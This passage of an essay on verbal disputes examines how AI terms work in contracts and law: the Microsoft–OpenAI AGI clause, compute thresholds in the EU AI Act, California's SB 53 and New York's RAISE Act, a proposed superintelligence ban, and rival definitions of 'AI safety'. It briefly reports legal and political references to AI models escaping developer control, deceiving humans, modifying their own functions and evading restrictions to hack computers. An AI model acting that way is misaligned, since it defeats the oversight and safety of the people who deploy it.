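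The quarrel that led to the amendment was apparently about OpenAI's dealings with Amazon, which the two companies could argue over without deciding whether any model was AGI. Foley reports that Amazon had become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents, and that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but didn't sue. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach its contract.

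### What went away with the clause

If OpenAI had declared a model to be AGI in January 2026, and Microsoft had agreed with it about everything the model could do, the two companies would still have needed to know how their contract used "AGI" to work out who owed what. Chalmers allows that verbal disputes can matter in this way when a contract contains the word. Microsoft could have ignored the same declaration in May 2026, because on the published terms OpenAI would have owed it the same share of revenue until the same date.

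Something close to the second case happened in September 2026, when Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an AGI era. A year earlier, that remark might have looked like the first step towards declaring AGI. By September, OpenAI's payments could end without anyone verifying AGI, and verifying it could not have ended them early.

Marcus and others disputed Brockman's view anyway. They had never had a stake in Microsoft's licence, so the end of the clause didn't change their reasons for caring about the word. A word's functional role can differ between settings, and in April "AGI" lost most of its role between Microsoft and OpenAI but kept it with investors and the press.

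While the clause stood, the companies could have had a real disagreement about how to use "AGI". If Microsoft wanted the panel to apply the word strictly and OpenAI wanted it applied generously, the panel couldn't have satisfied both. But once a contract defines a word, the first question is what the word means in that contract, and one side may simply have misread it. The companies would have been pressing for competing uses that the text allowed equally well only where the definition doesn't settle the question, as with hours and wages. When they chose a definition in 2023, they were doing conceptual ethics explicitly rather than negotiating through their use of the word.

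Money is the most likely reason for any such disagreement. In April Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the word "AGI", much as Ana and Ben, the foundation's invented advisers, could do to find out why they cared about it. The companies settled how long the payments would last, and neither has publicly gone on arguing with the other about what counts as AGI. We would expect this if the conflict had been commercial all along, but it would be surprising if either company had been defending a view about intelligence or about who ought to control it.

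Replacing the AGI clause with a fixed date doesn't show that the companies never needed the word, because the date and the clause divide the risk differently. Suppose OpenAI's payments are worth a steady $4 billion a year, and ignore the cap. If a panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2027, the April terms cost OpenAI three extra years of payments, or $12 billion. If the panel wouldn't have verified it until the end of 2035, and the old agreement had lasted that long, the new terms save OpenAI five years, or $20 billion. So under the old clause the companies were partly betting on how fast AI would progress, and the fixed date ended that bet. The amendment isn't an example of a definition dissolving a dispute, because the companies didn't discover that they had meant the same thing by "AGI" or find a clearer claim to disagree about.

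In 2019 it made sense to tie the clause to an event rather than a date, because nobody knew when AGI would come, and a nonprofit that wanted to keep it out of private hands couldn't have done so by picking a year. Describing the capability in other words would have worked just as well, but OpenAI had already built its mission around the word "AGI". By April 2026 Microsoft had a licence that would continue after AGI was reached, and the clause had mostly lost its original purpose.

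The contract changes are a flawed test of whether the word mattered. When OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause, they also ended exclusivity, stopped one set of payments and capped the other, so the clause may have gone because it was causing trouble or because it no longer fitted the rest of the deal. The reasons they gave, "flexibility" and "certainty", fit either explanation. The full agreements of 2023, 2025 and 2026 remain unpublished, and because OpenAI never declared AGI, the companies never argued a case before the panel.

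It also helped that Microsoft and OpenAI were the only parties and could amend the contract themselves. Thousands of researchers, funders and officials use the term "AI safety", and two of them couldn't make it stop mattering to the rest by agreeing on a date.

### Musk's lawsuits

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders, also tried to base a legal claim on the word "AGI". Fortune (2024) reported that Musk sued OpenAI in March 2024 for breaking what he called its founding agreement. He presented GPT-4 as the world's first AGI and complained that it was now in Microsoft's hands. OpenAI called the suit frivolous and incoherent. Siegler, in *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, thought it might prove the most important lawsuit in Silicon Valley for some time, and imagined it going before a jury that knew very little about the background.

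Musk had a reason to want the term used broadly, because AGI was supposed to fall outside Microsoft's licence. A broad use would also help OpenAI if it ever wanted to escape its deal with Microsoft, but a narrow one would help it against Musk. A company with such conflicting interests might sincerely hold a single view about AGI, but we could hardly infer that view from what it argued on any one occasion.

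At the 2026 trial, Musk instead accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning a nonprofit into a business. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for about two hours and rejected both claims because Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed with it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. They also did not have to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, so the verdict is no guide to how a court would interpret "most economically valuable work".

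## Does a precise legal definition end the argument? Thresholds for regulated models

Microsoft and OpenAI made a great deal of money depend on the phrase "most economically valuable work" without saying how to measure it. Legislators who regulate AI have often used numbers instead. A lawyer can tell whether California's law on advanced AI applies to a particular model by finding out how many arithmetic operations the developer used to train it, without having to decide what makes a model advanced. If defining a word ends the argument over it, there should be little argument over which models these laws cover.

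### Who the rules cover

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, describes a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

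Some general-purpose models also carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", and their providers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below this threshold to the group.

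California's SB 53 has no such presumption. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-use model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

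New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment the following March. The earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a "large developer" as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The change reduced the number of companies with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

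The US federal government uses the term "covered frontier model" but has published no numerical threshold for it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide when a model qualifies, using classified tests of its hacking abilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order specifies that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing.

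Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the 10²⁵ compute threshold in about twelve days and the 10²⁶ threshold in nearly four months.

### One model under several rules

Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, costing $80 million in computing power. It later improves the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 5 × 10²⁵ operations and costs $60 million. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and $140 million. Larkspur had revenue of $450 million last year, and it sells the model in the EU, California and New York.

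| Rule | After the first round (6 × 10²⁵) | After the second round (1.1 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, but Larkspur is not a large frontier developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, and Larkspur is a large developer |
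| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, but Larkspur is not a large frontier developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on classified tests of hacking ability | Depends on classified tests of hacking ability |

Two lawyers with these figures should agree on how California's law applies to Larkspur, even if they disagree about whether the company belongs at the frontier of AI. If California lowered its revenue threshold to $400 million, Larkspur would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. If the state raised the compute threshold to 10²⁷, Larkspur would have no duties under the law. New York's amendment would have spared Larkspur its heavier duties without any change in what its model can do.

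This agreement depends on a compute threshold, which can separate models of similar capability. If Larkspur had stopped its reinforcement learning at 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would have been 9.9 × 10²⁵, and neither state would have treated the model as a frontier model, although it would probably have been almost as capable.

Lawyers could still argue about close cases. Suppose instead that Larkspur's two rounds of training had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and that it had used another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. California counts "computing for the original training run" and for later modifications, but the definition doesn't mention computing used to produce training data. The lawyers might agree on everything Larkspur did but disagree about whether the total was above 10²⁶. Their dispute would be verbal, though much narrower than the one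 over "AGI", and a court or a short amendment could settle it.

### Arguments about where to draw the line

People can argue about what a threshold should be before it becomes law. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

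A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report. Newsom could reasonably have thought the threshold good enough for SB 53's requirements but not for SB 1047's. It makes little sense to ask whether 10²⁶ is the right definition of a frontier model until we know what the law will require of the model's developer.

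The California legislators who passed SB 53 say in its findings that they want to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also concede that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation, so they weren't claiming that a model below the threshold is safe.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to use training compute as a threshold at all. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is the best first filter, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and regulators can measure it early. They don't think it should determine on its own which precautions a developer has to take. Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain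 and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are likely to miss dangerous models. They seem to disagree more about how well compute predicts danger than about which dangers matter most, so better data on small models that turned out to be dangerous would be directly relevant.

New York's change from spending to revenue is harder to classify. A new company might raise $2 billion from investors, spend $300 million training a model and have almost no customers. Under the December 2025 version it would have had the heavier duties, because it spent so much on training. Under the amended version it doesn't, at least until its revenue grows. Someone who mainly fears what a powerful model could do has reason to prefer the spending test, while someone who mainly cares whether a company can afford to comply has reason to prefer the revenue test. But a legislator might have voted for the revenue test just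 to match California, without any view on whether $500 million is the right figure. Morrison Foerster says the closer match could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

The federal order measures what a model can do instead of using compute or revenue, but it tests only one kind of ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen might escape the designation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that narrow criteria and developers who decline to take part could leave gaps. It also saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, in the sense of keeping systems in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The order's test is better evidence of priorities than a compute threshold, because the officials who wrote it had to choose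 which harm to test for.

The same is true of the definitions of harm that go with the thresholds. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does something like helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A hiring model that wrongly turned away 100,000 women would not meet this definition. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the Commission would have at least some basis for considering the same case. The EU's compute threshold is also ten times lower, but comparing the thresholds alone would miss this difference in the harms covered.

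### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026 shows how much a legal definition can leave open. Its stated purpose, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was to stop companies from building machines that humans can't control. The bill hasn't become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

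"Superintelligence" usually refers to a theoretical AI that would surpass AGI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The bill sets a lower bar. It would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had outlined a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under that wording, a system that only just met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, by equalling a well-educated adult, would arguably have counted as superintelligent.

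The definition contains no number and doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. Suppose a system outperforms the average adult on 80% of cognitive tasks and the best specialist on 30%. Two prosecutors could accept both figures and still disagree about whether its developers had committed a crime, punishable in some cases by up to 20 years in prison. Rebecca Johnson asked OpenAI the same question about its phrase "generally smarter than humans", though that phrase carried no criminal penalty.

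A separate part of the bill does use a number. It would pause work on any system whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Larkspur would have to stop after its first round of training. The EU uses practically the same figure, but a developer that crosses it must test and report and can continue working. So someone could think 10²⁵ is about right for the European law and much too low for the American bill.

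The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that falls short of superintelligence but has even one "precursor" characteristic. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call mentions others, including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

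Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that leading companies' current models already have such characteristics. It cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether a particular speed-up in research is large enough to count, but points out that a model that automates research qualifies whatever the size of the speed-up.

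In September, two months before Reason's article, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That doesn't answer the objection, because a law could ban every leading model and still leave most AI alone. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the original bill, which Reason notes uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

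The sponsors may not think it a mistake for the ban to cover current models. They want to pause the most advanced work, and Sanders told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies that admit they are losing control make their products more advanced. If so, the sponsors and Reason agree about what today's models can do and roughly about what the bill would prohibit, but disagree about whether to prohibit it.

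Other critics object to the ban itself. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone. Redefining "superintelligence" alone would not resolve that objection.

### What the word does once a law defines it

Nearly all of this is open bargaining over policy. Hooker, Reason and the legislators in California and New York say which definition or threshold they favour or oppose, and most give reasons. Plunkett and Sundell would call some of it conceptual ethics, but it isn't metalinguistic negotiation in the strict sense, because the proposals are explicit.

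Even calling the argument "conceptual ethics" may make it sound too much like one about words. Legislators could rename large frontier developers "Category B developers" and the law would impose the same duties on them. Without using either term, legislators can still disagree about whether a company with $450 million in revenue should have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, which is the kind of remaining disagreement Chalmers's method is meant to find.

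A strict negotiation is more likely where a legal definition is vague. Suppose the European Commission and Larkspur agree on all the test results for Larkspur's model, which is well behind the best three models but ahead of almost everything else. An official says that it has high-impact capabilities, and Larkspur's lawyer says that it doesn't. The Act compares it with "the most advanced" models but doesn't specify how many models that includes. Each could be pressing for the reading that suits their side, but each might equally believe that the Act already has a definite meaning, which the other has misread. Both would probably make the argument explicit once they had to put it in writing.

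Outside the statute, politicians can use the defined word as loosely as anyone else. Suppose a supporter of the ban said on television that GPT-6 Astra was superintelligent, and an opponent who knew just as much about Astra said it wasn't. Neither would have to be using the bill's definition. They could be negotiating in the strict sense, for much the same reasons as people who argue about AGI in public. The day before the bill's release, President Trump, who opposes international controls on AI, told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

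The ordinary meaning of a word can also be a reason to change its legal definition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier" of AI development. The law doesn't define "frontier" on its own. If dozens of companies trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, an official could sensibly say that a model just above the threshold was no longer a frontier model, even though it was one under the law. The department also has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Compute and revenue meet those requirements more easily than tests of dangerous abilities do, even if such tests would identify frontier models better.

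American judges have sometimes considered a word's ordinary meaning even when a statute defines it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman with using a chemical weapon because she had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who burned a thumb. The statute defined "chemical weapon" broadly enough to include almost any harmful use of a chemical. The Supreme Court ruled for the woman, mainly because Congress hadn't clearly said it wanted to make ordinary local crimes federal. But Chief Justice John Roberts added that when a definition reaches much further than the word normally does, judges may take the normal meaning into account. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed, for a different reason, that the conviction couldn't stand, but he thought the ordinary meaning was irrelevant because Congress had defined the term. If a law defined "superintelligence"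 broadly enough to cover a model no better than today's, a lawyer defending the engineer who built it could make an argument similar to Roberts's.

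## Would a shared definition settle priorities? What counts as AI safety

A legislature can define "frontier model" for one law, but nobody can set the meaning of "AI safety" for all the universities, grant-makers, companies and governments that use the term when deciding whom to hire and what to fund. If they all adopted one definition, people would stop arguing about whether correcting a biased hiring program counts as AI safety work, though they might disagree as much as ever about whether to fund it.

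### Three boundaries for one field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions of the field. They defend the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as human extinction. The Engineering Conception counts AI research as AI safety only to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineers, who identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

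| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a biased hiring program | In | Out | In, if the team uses engineering methods |
| Arguing from theory that advanced AI would seek power | In | In | Out |
| Finding inputs that trick today's chatbots | In | In, if the results would help with future systems | In |
| Getting justice for people an algorithm has already harmed | Out | Out | Out |

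As the last row shows, the Safety Conception does not cover everything worth doing about AI, though it can sound as if it does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on justice for past victims, who may legitimately hold power, and how AI could improve political representation, unless that work also reduces harm.

Only the Catastrophic Conception puts one kind of harm ahead of the others. The Engineering Conception favours people with certain skills, whatever harm they worry about. The Safety Conception determines which projects belong to the field but doesn't rank them.

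Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but act on a narrower one. The Wikipedia entry they cite defines AI safety as preventing harmful consequences from AI in general, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the narrower practice unfortunate and want researchers to act on the broad definition.

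### What the concept is for

Their argument starts from the premise that a concept of AI safety should both explain why the research everyone recognises as AI safety belongs together and help reduce the harm AI systems cause.

They point out that many central topics in AI safety have no special connection with catastrophe. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, or who try to trick it into misbehaving, use much the same techniques whatever harm they have in mind. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training text, yet the Catastrophic Conception would separate research on hate speech from research on bomb-making instructions. The Engineering Conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to harm people, which is also central to the field.

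To compare how the conceptions affect harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. In the broad community, people rank projects solely by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and politicians consult experts on the same basis. In the other two, some useful projects automatically rank last. The catastrophe-minded community might also accept a paper that claims relevance to future systems but reject one that reports the same experiments without that claim. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products it sells now.

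This comparison favours the broad community because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that this community ranks projects by the harm they prevent. The Safety Conception determines which projects are eligible for funding, but not how to rank them. A real foundation that adopted it might divide its budget equally among all the harms on its list, or fund work on whichever harms are in the news.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini nearly grant this when they answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm. But someone who accepts their definition and scoring rule could suspect that it does, and fund the same projects that a supporter of the Catastrophic Conception would choose.

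### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safety" has widened but do not recommend a definition. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to expand horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour, and vertically, to milder behaviour. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It now also covers adults shunning a colleague, a horizontal expansion, and single or unintentional acts, a vertical one.

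Fearnley and Habli use as their baseline a definition common in safety science, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally, to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically, to include effects on users' mood and emotional wellbeing. The older standard was mainly concerned with death, injury and severe psychological damage.

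By this measure, human extinction and biased hiring are both late additions, so neither side in the argument over the hiring program can claim the original meaning. But the result depends on the baseline. It seems odd to class extinction as a new kind of harm, since it would surely harm human health, though Fearnley and Habli note that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency.

The phrase "AI safety" also seems to have a different history from the word "safety". Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that a small group of people used the phrase for most of the previous decade to refer to catastrophic and largely theoretical risks. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the field had always had a broad definition and that others were trying to narrow it. Someone who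 thinks "AI safety" already has a correct meaning would have to choose between these histories and then explain why people today should stick to the older usage.

Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether the expansion is progress, and describe both benefits and drawbacks. Risk assessors may now consider more of the ways a system can hurt someone. Developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, have more reason to specify which harms they mean. But the field has more to do than it can manage, its members quarrel over its scope, and "safety" could become too broad to guide anyone's work. Fearnley and Habli want researchers to state which conception of safety they are using, which is close to the advice of the dissolution view. But they also describe the expansion as a tool in struggles over resources and influence, and explicit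 definitions wouldn't remove the reasons for those struggles.

### One name or several

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends banning words that people use in different ways. He told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are different problems that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, also wanted more precision, and said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti agreed and compared the broad field to a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He feared that work on bioweapons would suffer if the public associated it with political fights over diversity.

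Yudkowsky also guessed that people who work on bias and scorn extinction risk were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work. He offered Albergotti no evidence about their motives, and Nelson's account suggests that they were just using the term as they always had. But if Yudkowsky is right, giving the two projects separate names would not end the dispute, because his opponents want to stop the work itself.

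Nelson argues that AI can also damage human rights, social justice and democracy, so the term "safety" should be broad enough to include protecting them. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, adds that a loosely defined word can help people cooperate. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different groups can share without agreeing on its exact meaning, and cites a White House order on AI that treated civil rights, jobs and biological weapons as safety issues. The order might have lost some supporters if it had defined safety more strictly.

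Wang also recalls a speech Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave during the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, where existential risk was the main concern. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harris was pressing her audience to apply "existential" to a harm they had left out, which comes close to a metalinguistic negotiation in the strict sense.

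Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wants people to stop talking about "AI safety". Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, argues that nobody worries about "laptop safety", because whether a laptop is safe depends on how someone uses it. He thinks the same is true of AI and prefers the term "responsible AI", which places responsibility on the people who build and use applications. He accepts that some machines are different, since a badly built aeroplane can crash even with a skilled pilot.

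Banning both of Ng's terms would leave open the factual question of whether an AI system can do serious harm even when its operators are careful. If it can, it resembles the aeroplane, and his main reason for changing the term fails. Ng also has a policy in mind. He believes the 2023 summit slowed AI development in Europe by wasting time on science-fiction fears, and he hopes that different language will speed up AI's benefits. But a researcher who feared losing control of AI could start saying "responsible AI" and still want development to slow down.

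### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of the bodies that test advanced AI for them. On February 14, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would have a new team studying criminal misuse of AI. But it also quoted Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias.

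Kyle seems to have been partly right. An earlier government document about the institute, which Fearnley and Habli quote, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms relevant to safety, so bias was officially part of the job. But in March 2024 Nelson had already complained that the UK had narrowed safety to technical issues with future AI systems, which suggests that bias was never the main concern.

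The institute continued to study dangers from AI systems themselves as well as from criminals. In *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) answered for the government in October 2025 and listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects, along with cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse. A minister later told the House of Lords that the institute was looking closely at alignment, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, said in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. The report still described the field as "AI safety and security research".

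Researchers who work on bias had more reason to mind. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had called for a broad definition of AI safety in 2023. Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example of the department's support for work on bias, but gave no budget for it. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the AI Security Institute had launched a £5 million fund, with grants of up to £200,000, for research on subjects such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. We would need to compare the department's spending on each kind of work before and after the change to know whether bias researchers lost funding because of it.

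In the United States, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, on June 3. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, look for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The old institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti. The change therefore removed some social concerns and added some about international competition.

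The security testing wasn't new. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* shows that the institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, set up a group in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks. By May 2026 the group included more than ten agencies.

Commentators read the change in opposite ways. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Parts of the announcement support each reading, because the centre kept its work on dangerous capabilities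 but acquired new aims.

Carvão and colleagues have good evidence that priorities changed, but most of it comes from what officials said rather than from the name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back, and he could have issued the same instructions to an institute with "safety" in its title. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a plan that kept "safety" in the name and on a draft press release that left the agency's responsibilities largely as they were.

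A second American renaming comes closer to isolating the effect of a name. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", with "super intelligence" as his preferred substitute. CAISI is now CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with almost the same description of the centre's job as in June 2025, except that "AI" has become "SI". Forecasters use "superintelligence" and "AI" to mean very different things, but the swap barely changed the centre's official job.

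The American centre has since had problems that are hard to blame on its name. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November it was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre still issues guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on evaluating how much AI adds to what people can do.

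The UK institute also dropped "safety" from its name, but a year later it had a large technical staff and was publishing reports. Political support and money are more likely than the names to explain the difference.

The name itself may still affect who applies, for example. Someone who studies discrimination might not think to send a proposal to a security institute, while a former intelligence analyst might. We would learn more about this from lists of applicants before and after the name change than from ministers' speeches.

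### If everyone accepted two terms

Suppose all sides agreed to use "safety₁" for preventing any harm from AI and "safety₂" for preventing catastrophe from future systems. Correcting the hiring program would then be safety₁ work but not safety₂ work, and nobody would have reason to argue about that.

Now suppose that Priya and Tom, who both accept these terms, advise a foundation with £10 million to spend. It could pay to correct hiring programs that wrongly reject 50,000 applicants a year, or fund research that might help to prevent a disaster that would kill 100 million people. Priya thinks the research would make the disaster less likely by one chance in a million, which would save 100 lives on average. Tom thinks the figure is one in a billion, which would save a tenth of a life on average. They disagree about what to fund largely because they disagree about the facts, and a better argument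 about the research could change either's mind.

Even if Tom accepted Priya's figure, he might still think the foundation owes more to people being treated unfairly now than to people a disaster might kill one day. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule, to fund whatever prevents the most harm, doesn't settle how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. Their disagreement would then be about priorities, and they could state all of it without using the word "safety".

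The two terms also wouldn't settle who should work with whom. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments apply to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risks, whatever people call it. They want AI companies to combine their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and conferences to accept work on both kinds of harm. Yudkowsky thinks it wiser to treat the two problems differently. This disagreement is partly about what works, and a company could learn something by merging its teams for a year and seeing whether the researchers solved more problems. But someone would have to lead the merged team and decide which problem to drop when time ran short.

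The old term would also survive in existing promises. If a donor left £10 million "for AI safety" in 2016, trustees who had learned to distinguish safety₁ from safety₂ would still have to decide which one the money was for. They could look for clues in the donor's letters, but if the donor had never considered the question, they would have to choose between the hiring programs and the disaster research themselves.

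## Do separate labels end the dispute? Open source and open weights

Many people now use separate terms for different meanings of "open" in AI. They call a model "open-weight" if a company publishes its weights and little else, and keep "open source" for releases that outsiders can also study and rebuild. If separate terms end a verbal dispute, people should no longer be arguing about which models are open.

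### What a developer can release

A developer collects training data, such as web pages and books, and writes code to clean the data and train the model. Training produces the weights, and more code runs the finished model. The developer usually also writes documentation on how the model works and where it fails. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest private.

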